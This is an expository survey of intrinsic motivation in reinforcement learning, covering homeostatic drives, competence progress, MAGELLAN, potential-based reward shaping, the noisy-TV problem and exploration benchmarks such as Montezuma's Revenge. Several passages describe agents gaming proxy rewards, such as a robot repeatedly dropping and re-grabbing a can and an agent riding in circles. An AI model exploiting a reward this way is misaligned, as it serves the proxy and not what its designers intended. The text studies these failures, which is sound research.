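Yoshida and Man describe homeostasis as an "intrinsic and obligatory motivation of all living creatures", but acknowledge that earlier researchers classed it as external. Yoshida and colleagues relate their framework to intrinsic motivation because in both cases the agent computes its own reward. Under the information-content definition, that makes the drive internal but not intrinsic. Keramati and Gutkin leave novelty out of their theory because they know of no bodily variable that novelty regulates.

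Yoshida and colleagues consider the two kinds of reward "complementary", and suggest using curiosity to help homeostatic agents explore. A robot with a full battery cannot reduce its drive any further, so it has no reason to look for a charger unless it has already learned that exploring leads to one. By the time its battery is low, it may not have enough charge left for a long search. If it also earned reward for information, it could explore the building while its battery was full and remember where the chargers were.

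The robot would also need to stop exploring before its battery runs out. Suppose it considers only the next step, a new corridor offers 8 bits of information, and both rewards have a weight of 1. If drive is the squared deficit, gaining two units of charge gives a reward of 4 at a deficit of 2, 8 at a deficit of 3, and 12 at a deficit of 4. The robot will therefore choose the corridor when its deficit is below 3 and the charger when it is above 3. If the designer gave information ten times the weight, the robot would keep exploring until its deficit reached 21, which is safe only if the battery holds more than 21 units.

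## What makes a reward task-dependent, and do self-set goals count?

The can-collecting robot earns a task reward because its owner wants cans. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards proxies. The designer hopes that an agent maximising the reward will also do what the designer intended.

### Turning a wish into a number

An agent can earn a proxy reward without doing what the designer intended. If the robot earns a point whenever its gripper closes on a can, it can repeatedly drop and pick up the same can. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a paddle with a ball on an elastic string. The designer could reward the number of bounces or the time the ball spends above the paddle, and an agent might satisfy either rule in a way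 nobody intended. When a rule is hard to write, a program can learn one from people's demonstrations or from their choices between two examples of behaviour.

Other tasks are easier to put into a formula. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, Dhakan and colleagues give

r = −c₁(x* − x)² − c₂(θ* − θ)²

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, the stars mark the desired values, and c₁ and c₂ set how much each error matters. This looks just like a penalty for homeostatic drive, with two regulated variables and two set points. If x and θ stood for battery charge and motor temperature, the same formula would describe a need. So the formula alone doesn't show that a reward is a task reward. We also have to know what the variables measure and who wants them at their targets.

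Some researchers use "task" more broadly. In *VendiRL*, Lintunen (2025) treats any reward function as defining a task. Looking for surprises is then a task too, so "task-dependent" no longer distinguishes one reward from another.

Lintunen's own system is a borderline case even on the narrower usage. An agent learns a fixed number of skills, and its reward is the effective number of different ones. Eight skills count as 1 if they all behave alike and as 8 if they have nothing in common. In one comparison, eight random skills scored 2.6 and eight trained skills scored 7.6. The user chooses how to measure similarity. If the program compares the skills' average positions by direction, the skills fan out around a central point. If it compares how much space they cover, some stay in a small area while others roam. The user wants a certain kind of variety but no particular behaviour, so this reward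 depends on the user's wishes less than a reward for cans does, but more than a reward for surprise.

### Is an extrinsic reward a fixed function?

Aubret and colleagues' criterion is whether a reward is a fixed function of the environment, independent of the agent's past experience. Applying it doesn't require knowing what anybody wants. It distinguishes a reward for cans, which stays the same, from a novelty bonus, which shrinks with every visit.

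The criterion works less well for empowerment, which looks extrinsic because it doesn't depend on the agent's past. Aubret and colleagues still list empowerment among intrinsic motivations, though they leave it out of their survey because they know of no successful use of it for exploration in complex environments. Lintunen makes the weaker claim that intrinsic rewards typically change over time. Oudeyer and Kaplan count both adaptive and fixed motivations as intrinsic.

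Hunger causes the opposite problem, because the value of a meal depends on how hungry the agent is, and therefore on what it has already eaten. A defender of the criterion can reply that the deficit is part of the agent's present state. The rule that turns deficits into rewards never changes, and two robots with the same charge get the same reward for charging, however they reached it.

But this reply also applies to novelty, since a count bonus becomes a fixed function of the state once the state includes the counts. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) includes the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards in its state, which makes every bonus that a program can calculate from experience a fixed function of the state.

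We could repair the criterion by letting the state include the agent's body and surroundings but not what it has learned or remembered. The reward for charging would then be fixed, but the count bonus would not. However, a robot's memory is as much a part of its body as its battery, so we can apply this criterion only if we know what each part is for. Empowerment would also still be classified as extrinsic.

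A task reward can also depend on the past. Suppose the owner wants one photograph of every room and gives the robot a point for the first picture of each. Another designer, who wants a curious robot, gives a point for the first visit to each room. If the robot takes a picture whenever it enters a room, the two rewards are equal at every step. Renaming the rooms would change neither reward, so the relabelling test can't distinguish them. A reward that fades with experience is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that its designer meant it to encourage exploration.

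### When "intrinsic" means "helps learning"

Some recent work on language models uses the words differently again. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. A model's reward for a response was

R = γᴷ·r_correct + r_format

where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its reasoning. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.82 after 200 tokens of reasoning and 0.67 after 400. The formatting reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, does not shrink. On a set of school problems, one model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91 per cent.

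Ayoub and colleagues call the reward for correctness extrinsic, because it comes from the environment, and the reward for formatting intrinsic, because it only helps the model learn. But the formatting reward follows a fixed rule, so it is extrinsic by Aubret and colleagues' criterion. It also fails the relabelling test, since a model that used other tags just as consistently would earn nothing. Ryan and Deci's definition reverses the labels, because by extrinsic motivation they mean doing something for the sake of something else.

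Ayoub and colleagues are in effect distinguishing an end from a means, which is a sensible way to decide which reward should shrink as the reasoning gets longer. Their results don't depend on the label. Lidayan and colleagues report a more common usage, in which "intrinsic motivation" refers to bonuses that suit many environments and "reward shaping" to bonuses designed for a particular task. Under that usage, the formatting reward would be shaping.

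### Goals that nobody assigned

A child throws a ball at a bin, gets it in, takes it out and throws again. The child has a goal and can tell whether each throw succeeded, but evidently doesn't want the ball in the bin for its own sake. Behaviour can therefore be goal-directed without being extrinsically motivated.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a machine's goal as a compact description, such as a target position or a sentence, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. The function might give 1 point when the agent is close enough and 0 otherwise, or subtract more points the further away the agent is.

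Such a function is the same whether the agent or a person chose the goal. Dhakan and colleagues designed reward functions for several types of goal and intended them for goals of any origin. When the goal is to maintain a state, the agent gets a higher reward within a set distance of that state and a lower one otherwise. They call these rewards intrinsic because the same formulas can apply to any task. But if the state to maintain were a full battery, the formula would reward the robot for meeting a need.

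To classify the motivation, we have to ask why the agent took up the goal. For Oudeyer and Kaplan, a self-set goal is interesting because of "the properties of the achievement process", such as how difficult it is or how fast the agent is improving, and not because of what the goal means. On this account, a robot that practises reaching for a cup because it is getting better at it is intrinsically motivated, and it would be just as interested in reaching for a brick if it were improving as fast.

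An agent can also set itself goals for extrinsic reasons. The can-collecting robot might choose to go to the kitchen because it often finds cans there. Aubret and colleagues describe programs in which a "manager" chooses goals and a "worker" receives reward for reaching them. If the manager chooses goals in order to collect more cans, going to the kitchen is only a means to that end, like the child's bicycle ride to the tennis court.

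Colas and colleagues call agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if they are intrinsically motivated to set, pursue and master their own goals. In practice they apply the term to any system in which the agent selects its goals, even if engineers wrote the list of goals and the functions that measure success. Most of the systems in their survey start from such a list.

One example from Colas and colleagues stretches the term "autotelic". Agent57, a program that plays video games, chooses at the start of each game how much weight to give to exploring and how much to the score. Colas and colleagues suggest that we can see this weight as a goal, though Agent57's designers did not describe it as one, and the program that selects it as part of the agent, which would make Agent57 autotelic. But this changes only what we count as part of the agent, not what the program does. If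 the selector favours whichever weight leads to the highest score, the resulting goals are internal to the agent but still extrinsic.

### Getting better as a reward

Oudeyer and Kaplan set out how an agent could choose goals for the sake of improving. The robot picks a goal g, which is a set of sensor readings it would like to bring about. It tries to reach the goal until it succeeds or runs out of time. It then measures the error e, the distance between the readings it wanted and the readings it got. Its reward is its competence progress, the fall in error since it last tried the same goal:

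r = C·(e_previous − e_latest)

where C is a constant. Finally, the robot chooses its next goal so as to earn as much of this reward as possible in the future.

Suppose a robot arm has three goals: to touch the table just below its gripper, a cup some way off, and a ceiling lamp 50 centimetres out of reach. It tries each goal five times, and C is 1.

| Goal | Error at each attempt (cm) | Progress at attempts 2 to 5 | Total progress |
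|---|---|---|---|
| Table (easy) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cup (learnable) | 20, 12, 6, 2, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 0 | 18 |
| Lamp (impossible) | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Only the cup is rewarding, and only until the robot has learned all it can. Oudeyer and Kaplan also list a reward equal to the error itself, which would draw the robot to its hardest challenges. It would then reach for the lamp forever and earn 50 points each time.

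As with a homeostatic drive, the robot can't gain extra reward by deliberately increasing its error. Without discounting, its total reward for each goal is always the starting error minus the final error.

Competence progress differs from progress in prediction. A robot may predict exactly how far short its throw will fall and still be unable to throw any further. Competence progress measured as a distance depends on units, as prediction error does. If the robot also had goals for the brightness of a lamp, the designer would have to decide how many units of brightness equal a centimetre. Many programs avoid this choice by using the success rate, the fraction of attempts that reach the goal.

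Colas and colleagues point out that choosing goals by medium difficulty, rather than by measured progress, fails when success depends on chance. If the goal is for a coin to land heads, a robot will succeed half the time however long it practises, so the goal will always look moderately difficult even though the robot's average progress is zero.

Many programs use the absolute value of progress, so that the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse, perhaps because it has forgotten something. This makes chance a problem again, because random rises and falls no longer cancel. If the program compares single tosses, the coin's absolute progress averages 0.5. If it compares the success rate over 50 attempts with the rate over the previous 50, the average falls to about 0.08. Longer records reduce this effect but require many attempts at every goal.

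### Progress on thousands of goals

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent has too many goals to practise each one often. Their agent was a small language model in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. It could pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores, and feed the grown herbivores to young carnivores. Growing a carnivore took at least ten actions in the right order.

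Each goal combined an instruction with a set of available objects, and most combinations were impossible, for example because there was no water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 per cent were impossible, 16 per cent involved only picking something up, and 0.1 per cent, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, or 20 attempts per goal if the agent divided them equally, which is too few to fill a separate record of 100 attempts for each goal.

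MAGELLAN predicts success instead of keeping separate records. A second copy of the language model reads a goal and estimates the probability that the agent will achieve it. The program compares this estimate with that of an older saved version of the same predictor:

progress(g) = |P_now(g) − P_old(g)|

If the estimate for growing a carrot has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 and the estimate for picking up a chair has risen from 0.98 to 0.99, the agent is 30 times as likely to choose the carrot. When the agent succeeds with the carrot, the predictor also raises its estimates for similar goals, including ones the agent has never tried. The agent chooses some goals at random, because a goal it always fails shows no progress. The share of random choices falls from 100 per cent at the start to 20 per cent.

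Gaven and colleagues ran each method eight times. MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90 per cent on every type of possible goal, while random choice and a program that kept a separate record for each goal did not. A program that tracked progress by group did better than MAGELLAN, but only because experts had sorted the goals for it and put all the impossible ones into one group. On goals that were not part of training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the program using expert groups and 0.53 for the one keeping separate records.

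In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. MAGELLAN adapted well if the agent was making progress when the goals changed, because it could recognise similar goals among the new ones. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no basis for choosing among them, and the expert groups led to new skills sooner. Gaven and colleagues caution against generalising from a small model in a controlled world.

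In MAGELLAN, the agent's interest in a goal depends on how its chance of success is changing, not on whether anyone wants the goal achieved. In this respect MAGELLAN fits the information-content definition better than systems in which a language model judges which goals are interesting. It still uses meaning, because its predictor relies on relations between words to estimate which goals are alike. But when the experimenters kept the language model's original representation of the goals fixed, the agent got no further than growing plants, so what the model had already learned about words was not enough.

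Engineers also supplied the goals and the test for success. The agent earned 1 point whenever it achieved its current goal, and progress only determined which goal it tried next. MAGELLAN's agent therefore gains nothing by failing, whereas an agent rewarded directly for absolute progress could collect reward by alternately failing and succeeding.

### How a bonus can change the best policy

The usual weighted sum of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can change which behaviour is best. Yu and colleagues write the sum with a single weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

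r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext

Suppose a robot can either collect 2 cans an hour or watch a random display that gives it 10 bits of surprise an hour. If its reward weights surprise by λ and cans by 1 − λ, collecting earns 2(1 − λ) an hour and watching earns 10λ, so the two are equal when λ is 1/6. If λ is smaller, the robot collects cans, and if λ is larger, it watches the display for as long as it runs.

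The weight λ is meaningful only relative to the units used to measure surprise. With λ = 0.2, watching the display earns 2 points an hour and collecting cans earns 1.6. If the designer calculates surprise with natural logarithms, the display gives 6.9 units an hour instead of 10. Watching then earns only 1.4 points, so the robot returns to collecting cans.

A bonus for information gain would do less harm here, since the robot would learn nothing from the display. The bonus could still lead the robot down corridors that contain no cans, but only until the robot knew them. Rewards that never run out carry the greatest risk, and they include ordinary task-related hints as well as rewards for surprise. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that learns to ride a bicycle to a distant place and earns extra reward for keeping its balance. If turning towards the destination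 risks a fall, the agent may earn the most reward by riding in circles.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

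F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent applies to its other rewards. Over N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't change its starting state s₀, so only the last state could make a difference. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, that term shrinks to nothing. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the bonuses add the same amount to every policy, and the best policy stays the best.

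For example, let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let places A and B have potentials of 1 and 2. Going from A to B gives a reward of 0.8, and going back gives −1.1. After discounting, the round trip totals 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19. Staying at A for two steps gives −0.1 each time, which also totals −0.19 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by making the round trip instead.

Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling the reward, any change without this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

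A homeostatic drive is partly a reward of this kind. If potential is minus the drive D, the reward for reducing drive from D to D′ splits into two parts:

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The first bracket is a potential-based bonus, which cannot affect the best policy. Only the remaining penalty gives the agent a reason to stay near its set points. That penalty disappears when γ is 1, so the agent in the earlier example had to discount future rewards.

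Most information rewards don't fit the original formula because they depend on what the agent has already seen, not just where it is. Lidayan and colleagues extend the proof to potentials that depend on the whole history. For ordinary reinforcement learning, they require that the potential never decrease and never exceed some limit. A potential equal to the number of different rooms visited so far meets both conditions. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has seen 10 rooms earns 0.89 for entering a new one and −0.1 for any other step. Once it has seen all 20 rooms in the building, it earns −0.2 at every step whatever it does, so the bonus no longer influences its choices. The total surprise from watching coin tosses fails the second condition because it has no limit, and watching another toss would always earn 0.99 more than looking away.

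*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts existing bonuses in tasks that end so that, after discounting, they total zero along every route. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the method gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the last step. If a robot with γ = 0.9 receives a bonus of 1 at each of its first two steps and finishes at the third, the method subtracts 1.9/0.81, or about 2.35, at the third step. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. In tests in two small grid worlds, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

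A bonus that sums to zero can still help, because an agent early in training may learn about the immediate bonuses well before it learns about the deduction at the end. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) guarantees only that an agent cannot exploit the bonus once it has settled on an optimal policy, so the guarantee does not cover this early period. Once its policy is optimal, the agent also has no reason to seek information that won't help with its task, even though it was trained with a bonus for information.

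## What do agents do when information is their reward?

### A robot on a play mat

In an early test of learning progress on a physical robot, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a small robot dog, on a baby's play mat and rewarded it only for improving its predictions. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite. It controlled these movements by choosing five numbers, such as the angle of its head and the strength of the blow. It could bite one toy and set another swinging. Three sensors registered whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. At first it had not learned that it had to aim at a toy to bite it, and an action chosen at random would rarely have affected the bite or swing sensors.

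In one run, the robot first acted at random. For a while it only moved its head, then it bit in all directions, and then it bashed without looking anywhere in particular. Next it looked around one of the toys and learned how the toy went in and out of view. After that it began to bite the toy it could bite, and finally to bash the toy that would swing. Nobody had rewarded biting or bashing in themselves, and each activity stopped earning reward once the robot could predict its results, so the robot moved on.

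A run on the real robot took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times to find out how typical the sequence was. The robot came to bite the right toy repeatedly in every run, and to bash the right one in 78 per cent of runs. The full sequence, in which the robot looked first and both biting and bashing were aimless before they were successful, appeared in 34 per cent.

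The play mat contained few distractions. The toys carried visual tags and stopped moving before each new action, and the three sensors picked out events that engineers had thought worth detecting. An earlier experiment with a simulated robot included something the robot could not learn. The robot made sounds, and their pitch determined what a toy did. The toy's response was easy to predict in one range of pitch, unpredictable in another, and dependent on the speed of the robot's motors in a third. The robot practised the easy range first. After about 3,000 actions in a typical run, it switched to the range where motor speed mattered and spent 85 per cent of its actions there. Over 100 repetitions, it learned this range about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

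### Curiosity without a score

Later researchers moved to video games, where agents can gather experience much faster. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The agents never received the score. They also received no signal when a game ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for each step it stays alive will reach a high score.

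Most of the scores rose anyway. Agents using the action-related features of the intrinsic curiosity module outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained network did so in 70 per cent. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the program running the game malfunctioned.

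Curiosity can raise an agent's score in Breakout. As the ball knocks out bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and which offers little curiosity reward. The agent therefore avoids dying and collects points as a by-product.

A random player is easy to beat, but the curious agents failed to do so in at least a quarter of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues name Atlantis and Ice Hockey as games where curiosity could do worse than random play.

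### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that earns reward for prediction error can get stuck on anything it will never learn to predict. The standard example is a television showing static, so researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It can also happen with things that aren't random. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce follows the laws of mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know the exact physical properties of its body and the wall.

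Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in their study of 54 environments, so they set out to produce it. An agent in a maze of nine rooms earned a point for reaching a distant goal. Without a curiosity bonus it never found the goal, and with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal if trained for long enough.

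The problem soon turned up in Montezuma's Revenge, a commercial game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps. Researchers often use a version that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room can't predict whether its next step will take it across. Burda and colleagues found in their work on random network distillation that an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

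Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still called robust exploration in the presence of noisy televisions an open problem. They argue that many existing methods escape the noise only after collecting a lot of data. Their method goes back to rewarding learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large an error the previous version of the first network would have made. The reward is the log of the estimated old error minus the log of the actual new error. Errors on static stay about the same between versions, so static earns almost no reward.

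Hou and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed and equally strong everywhere, an idealised form of this reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further condition, it is zero only when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality sets only a minimum, so it doesn't rule out a large reward for a small gain. In tests with noisy images, a three-dimensional maze and Atari games, the reward settled faster than those of competing methods, and the agents explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games.

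### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became a standard test because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Agents rewarded according to pseudo-counts in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) explored 15 rooms. With random network distillation as the only reward, one agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues then combined this reward with the game score and compared agents on six games whose rewards are hard to find.

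| Game | Random network distillation | Prediction-error bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. In Pitfall!, no agent found any positive reward. Most of the experiments used nearly two billion frames of play, so the comparison with people is about final scores, not speed of learning.

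Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents rarely finished the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, a player has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh those points. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once, scoring 17,500.

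The scores also depend on the learning algorithm that uses the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) paired several bonuses with the same, stronger algorithm and tuned each on Montezuma's Revenge. Pseudo-counts then scored about 5,000 points, matching the newer bonuses. Later work by the same group suggested that across Atari games, none of the bonuses tested did better than taking an occasional random action, according to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025).

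### Games that lead the player on

Burda and colleagues suggest that pure curiosity succeeds in games because designers arrange levels so that players keep meeting new things as they make progress. An agent that looks for novelty in such a game will go to many of the places where the points are. Its high score therefore partly reflects the game's design, which limits what the result proves about curiosity.

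Outside games, curiosity can easily conflict with an agent's task. A robot that guards a door has to stay beside it all night, and curiosity would lead it away. The two can also conflict within a game. Once agents with random network distillation had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began interacting with dangerous objects, which earned them the novelty bonus but no points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think these situations stayed novel because they are difficult to reach, so the agents had seen few of them.

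A fairer test would use tasks that nobody designed to be interesting, or at least vary the tasks enough to see where the benefit stops. Two recent comparisons partly do this.

### Comparing the rewards

Kayal and colleagues tested four intrinsic rewards on small grid puzzles: a count bonus, the prediction error of the intrinsic curiosity module, a reward for the randomness of the agent's own actions, and DIAYN. DIAYN gives the agent a random label at the start of each episode and rewards it for visiting places from which a classifier can guess the label, so that the agent learns a distinct skill for each label. They added the first three rewards to the task reward. DIAYN worked badly when combined with the task reward, so they used it alone for 25 million frames and then trained the agent on the task for 15 million.

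In the hardest puzzle, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and earned nothing until the end. The table gives the average number of frames, over five runs, that the agent took to reach the goal for the first time and for the third time.

| Reward added to the task reward | First success | Third success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 million | 3.19 million |
| Count bonus | 0.50 million | 0.78 million |
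| Prediction error | 1.09 million | 1.68 million |
| Randomness of actions | 0.59 million | 3.30 million |
| None, after DIAYN training | 2.09 million | 2.52 million |

The count bonus did best, though its five runs varied so much that the standard deviation of the first figure was as large as the average. An agent acting at random found the goal quickly but seldom returned to it. The agent never reached the goal in 25 million frames of training with DIAYN alone. In another puzzle, with four similar rooms, an agent trained with DIAYN reached the goal in about 2,100 frames, compared with 25,000 for an agent with no intrinsic reward.

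The ranking changed when the agents saw images instead of a coded description of the grid. The program had to turn each image into a short code before counting it, and the codes left out important details. In a smaller version of the key puzzle, the count bonus delayed the first success from about 31,000 frames to 93,000. Kayal and colleagues tested only one reward of each type, and only in grid worlds.

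In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared a much broader set of 24 intrinsic rewards. Each agent explored to earn its intrinsic reward while a network learned to predict the consequences of its actions. A separate part of the program then practised a task inside this learned model. Task rewards did not affect where the agent explored, so its later success at the task depended on whether exploring for intrinsic reward had produced useful experience.

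On 25 movement tasks in which agents received readings from the simulated body's joints, many of the intrinsic rewards did as well as training on the task itself. This is better evidence that curiosity is useful than a game score, because nobody designed walking to reward the search for novelty. Results were weaker in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, which the agents saw as images. The best method there reached 51 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the task. Many rewards for visiting varied states or for having distinguishable effects were no better than random exploration, but plain prediction error did well. In image-based tasks that combine several steps, the best reward multiplied novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life.

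People still explore much more efficiently than agents. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared the two in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based. People who did better in the game consistently had higher entropy and empowerment. The correlation doesn't show that they were looking for variety or control, since anyone who gets far in the game will see more of it and be able to do more.

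### A machine with an alarm

When an agent explores badly in an experiment, its reward may favour the wrong behaviour, or its learning algorithm may have failed to find the right one. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, isolate the first possibility by deriving what an agent would do if it maximised its reward perfectly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but not when, and then the display stays off. In play mode, the display stays on but reveals nothing about the alarm. It shows a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn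 from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether an agent could use the record from one to simulate the record from the other. Suppose an agent has inspected the machine and wants to simulate what it would have observed in play mode. It can toss a coin for each colour, work out the digits from the buttons it would have pressed, and copy its own record of the alarm. The result has the same probabilities as a real record from play mode, whichever machine the agent has.

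An agent in play mode can't do the reverse. If the alarm has been silent for a thousand steps, it may never ring, or it may ring at step 1,001, so the agent would have to guess what inspection would have revealed. Viteri and colleagues measure the agent's error as the largest difference, across all events and possible worlds, between the probability its method gives an event and the true probability. A fair guess has an error of ½, the lowest possible without inspection. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

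Inspection therefore strictly dominates play. One policy strictly dominates another if, in every possible world, its record can eventually reproduce any finite record of the other to any required accuracy, and the reverse is not true. The agent has unlimited time to collect evidence, but it can't go back and choose the other mode.

### Why three rewards lead to play

Viteri and colleagues assign half the probability to an alarm that never rings, a quarter to one that rings at the first opportunity, an eighth to one that rings at the second, and so on. After the start, the display and the alarm take turns. The table shows the average reward at each step, in bits.

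| Step | Surprise, inspection | Surprise, play | Information gain, inspection | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| All later steps | 0.25 | no limit | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Total | 3 | no limit | 2 | 2 |

Both choices give the same surprise at first, because the first observation in play mode is also random. After that, play gives more surprise at every step. Most of the difference comes from the colours, which never become predictable. An agent that maximises discounted surprise will therefore choose play, whatever its discount factor.

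The count bonus also leads the agent to skip inspection, but for a different reason. The machine has four possible outputs, which Viteri and colleagues number 0 to 3. After inspection nearly every output is 0, so its count rises quickly and its bonus shrinks, while play keeps producing several different outputs. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspects can earn at most 18 points, while one that plays can earn at least 18.6. For any fixed period of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest total skips inspection. If there is no time limit, the total is infinite for every policy, so the reward no longer favours either choice.

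Empowerment is highest in play mode because the agent controls the digit. This control is worth 1 bit whenever the display is next, and the agent permanently loses it by inspecting. This result is a reason to reject empowerment only if someone wants to use empowerment to make agents explore.

The standard is arguably too strict. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent in play mode puts the probability that the alarm will ring later at only about 1 in 1,000, so for most purposes it knows the answer. Play fails only because the comparison uses the worst-case delay, which has no limit. If the alarm had to ring within ten opportunities or not at all, the agent could wait for all ten, and play would eventually reveal as much as inspection.

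The objection is reasonable for the alarm, but the same rewards can go wrong when there are only two possible worlds. If agents had to choose permanently among the four screens from the earlier example, one rewarded for surprise would choose the coin and one rewarded for empowerment would choose the lamp. Neither would ever learn the unknown digit at screen C.

Viteri and colleagues give a similar two-world example for the theory that agents maximize the entropy of their actions and future states. One action reveals an unknown bit, and the other leads to a random place. Each choice adds entropy, and the second action adds another bit of entropy, so the best policy reveals the unknown bit only one time in three.

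### When information gain succeeds

An agent rewarded for information gain is not drawn to the colours, but it can still fail in the alarm case. Its initial uncertainty is 2 bits, and on average both choices eventually remove all of it. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, while in play mode the silence gradually convinces the agent that the alarm will never ring. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, it has no reason to prefer inspection. With any discount factor between 0 and 1, earlier information is worth more, so the agent inspects. It also inspects if it maximises total information gain over any fixed number of steps.

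Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always favours a strictly dominating policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. This is because the agent then can't neglect any world without losing a noticeable amount of information. For example, if the least probable world has probability 0.01 and the average error is 0.001, the error in any one world is at most 0.1. As the average error falls to zero, the worst error must too. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest probability, and the worst error can stay at ½ while the average falls to zero.

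The proof extends to some infinite sets of worlds. Besides giving each world a positive probability, the agent must begin with finite uncertainty, and the set of worlds must be compact. Roughly, this means that if a series of possible worlds behaves more and more like some limiting world over every finite period, the limiting world must also be in the set. The alarm machines don't meet this condition. As the delay gets longer, they come to resemble a machine that never rings even though inspection indicates that it will, and the agent has ruled out such a machine. If the agent gave that machine some probability, waiting would never distinguish it from a machine that inspection correctly shows has no alarm to come. Inspection would then yield more information in total, and the tie would disappear.

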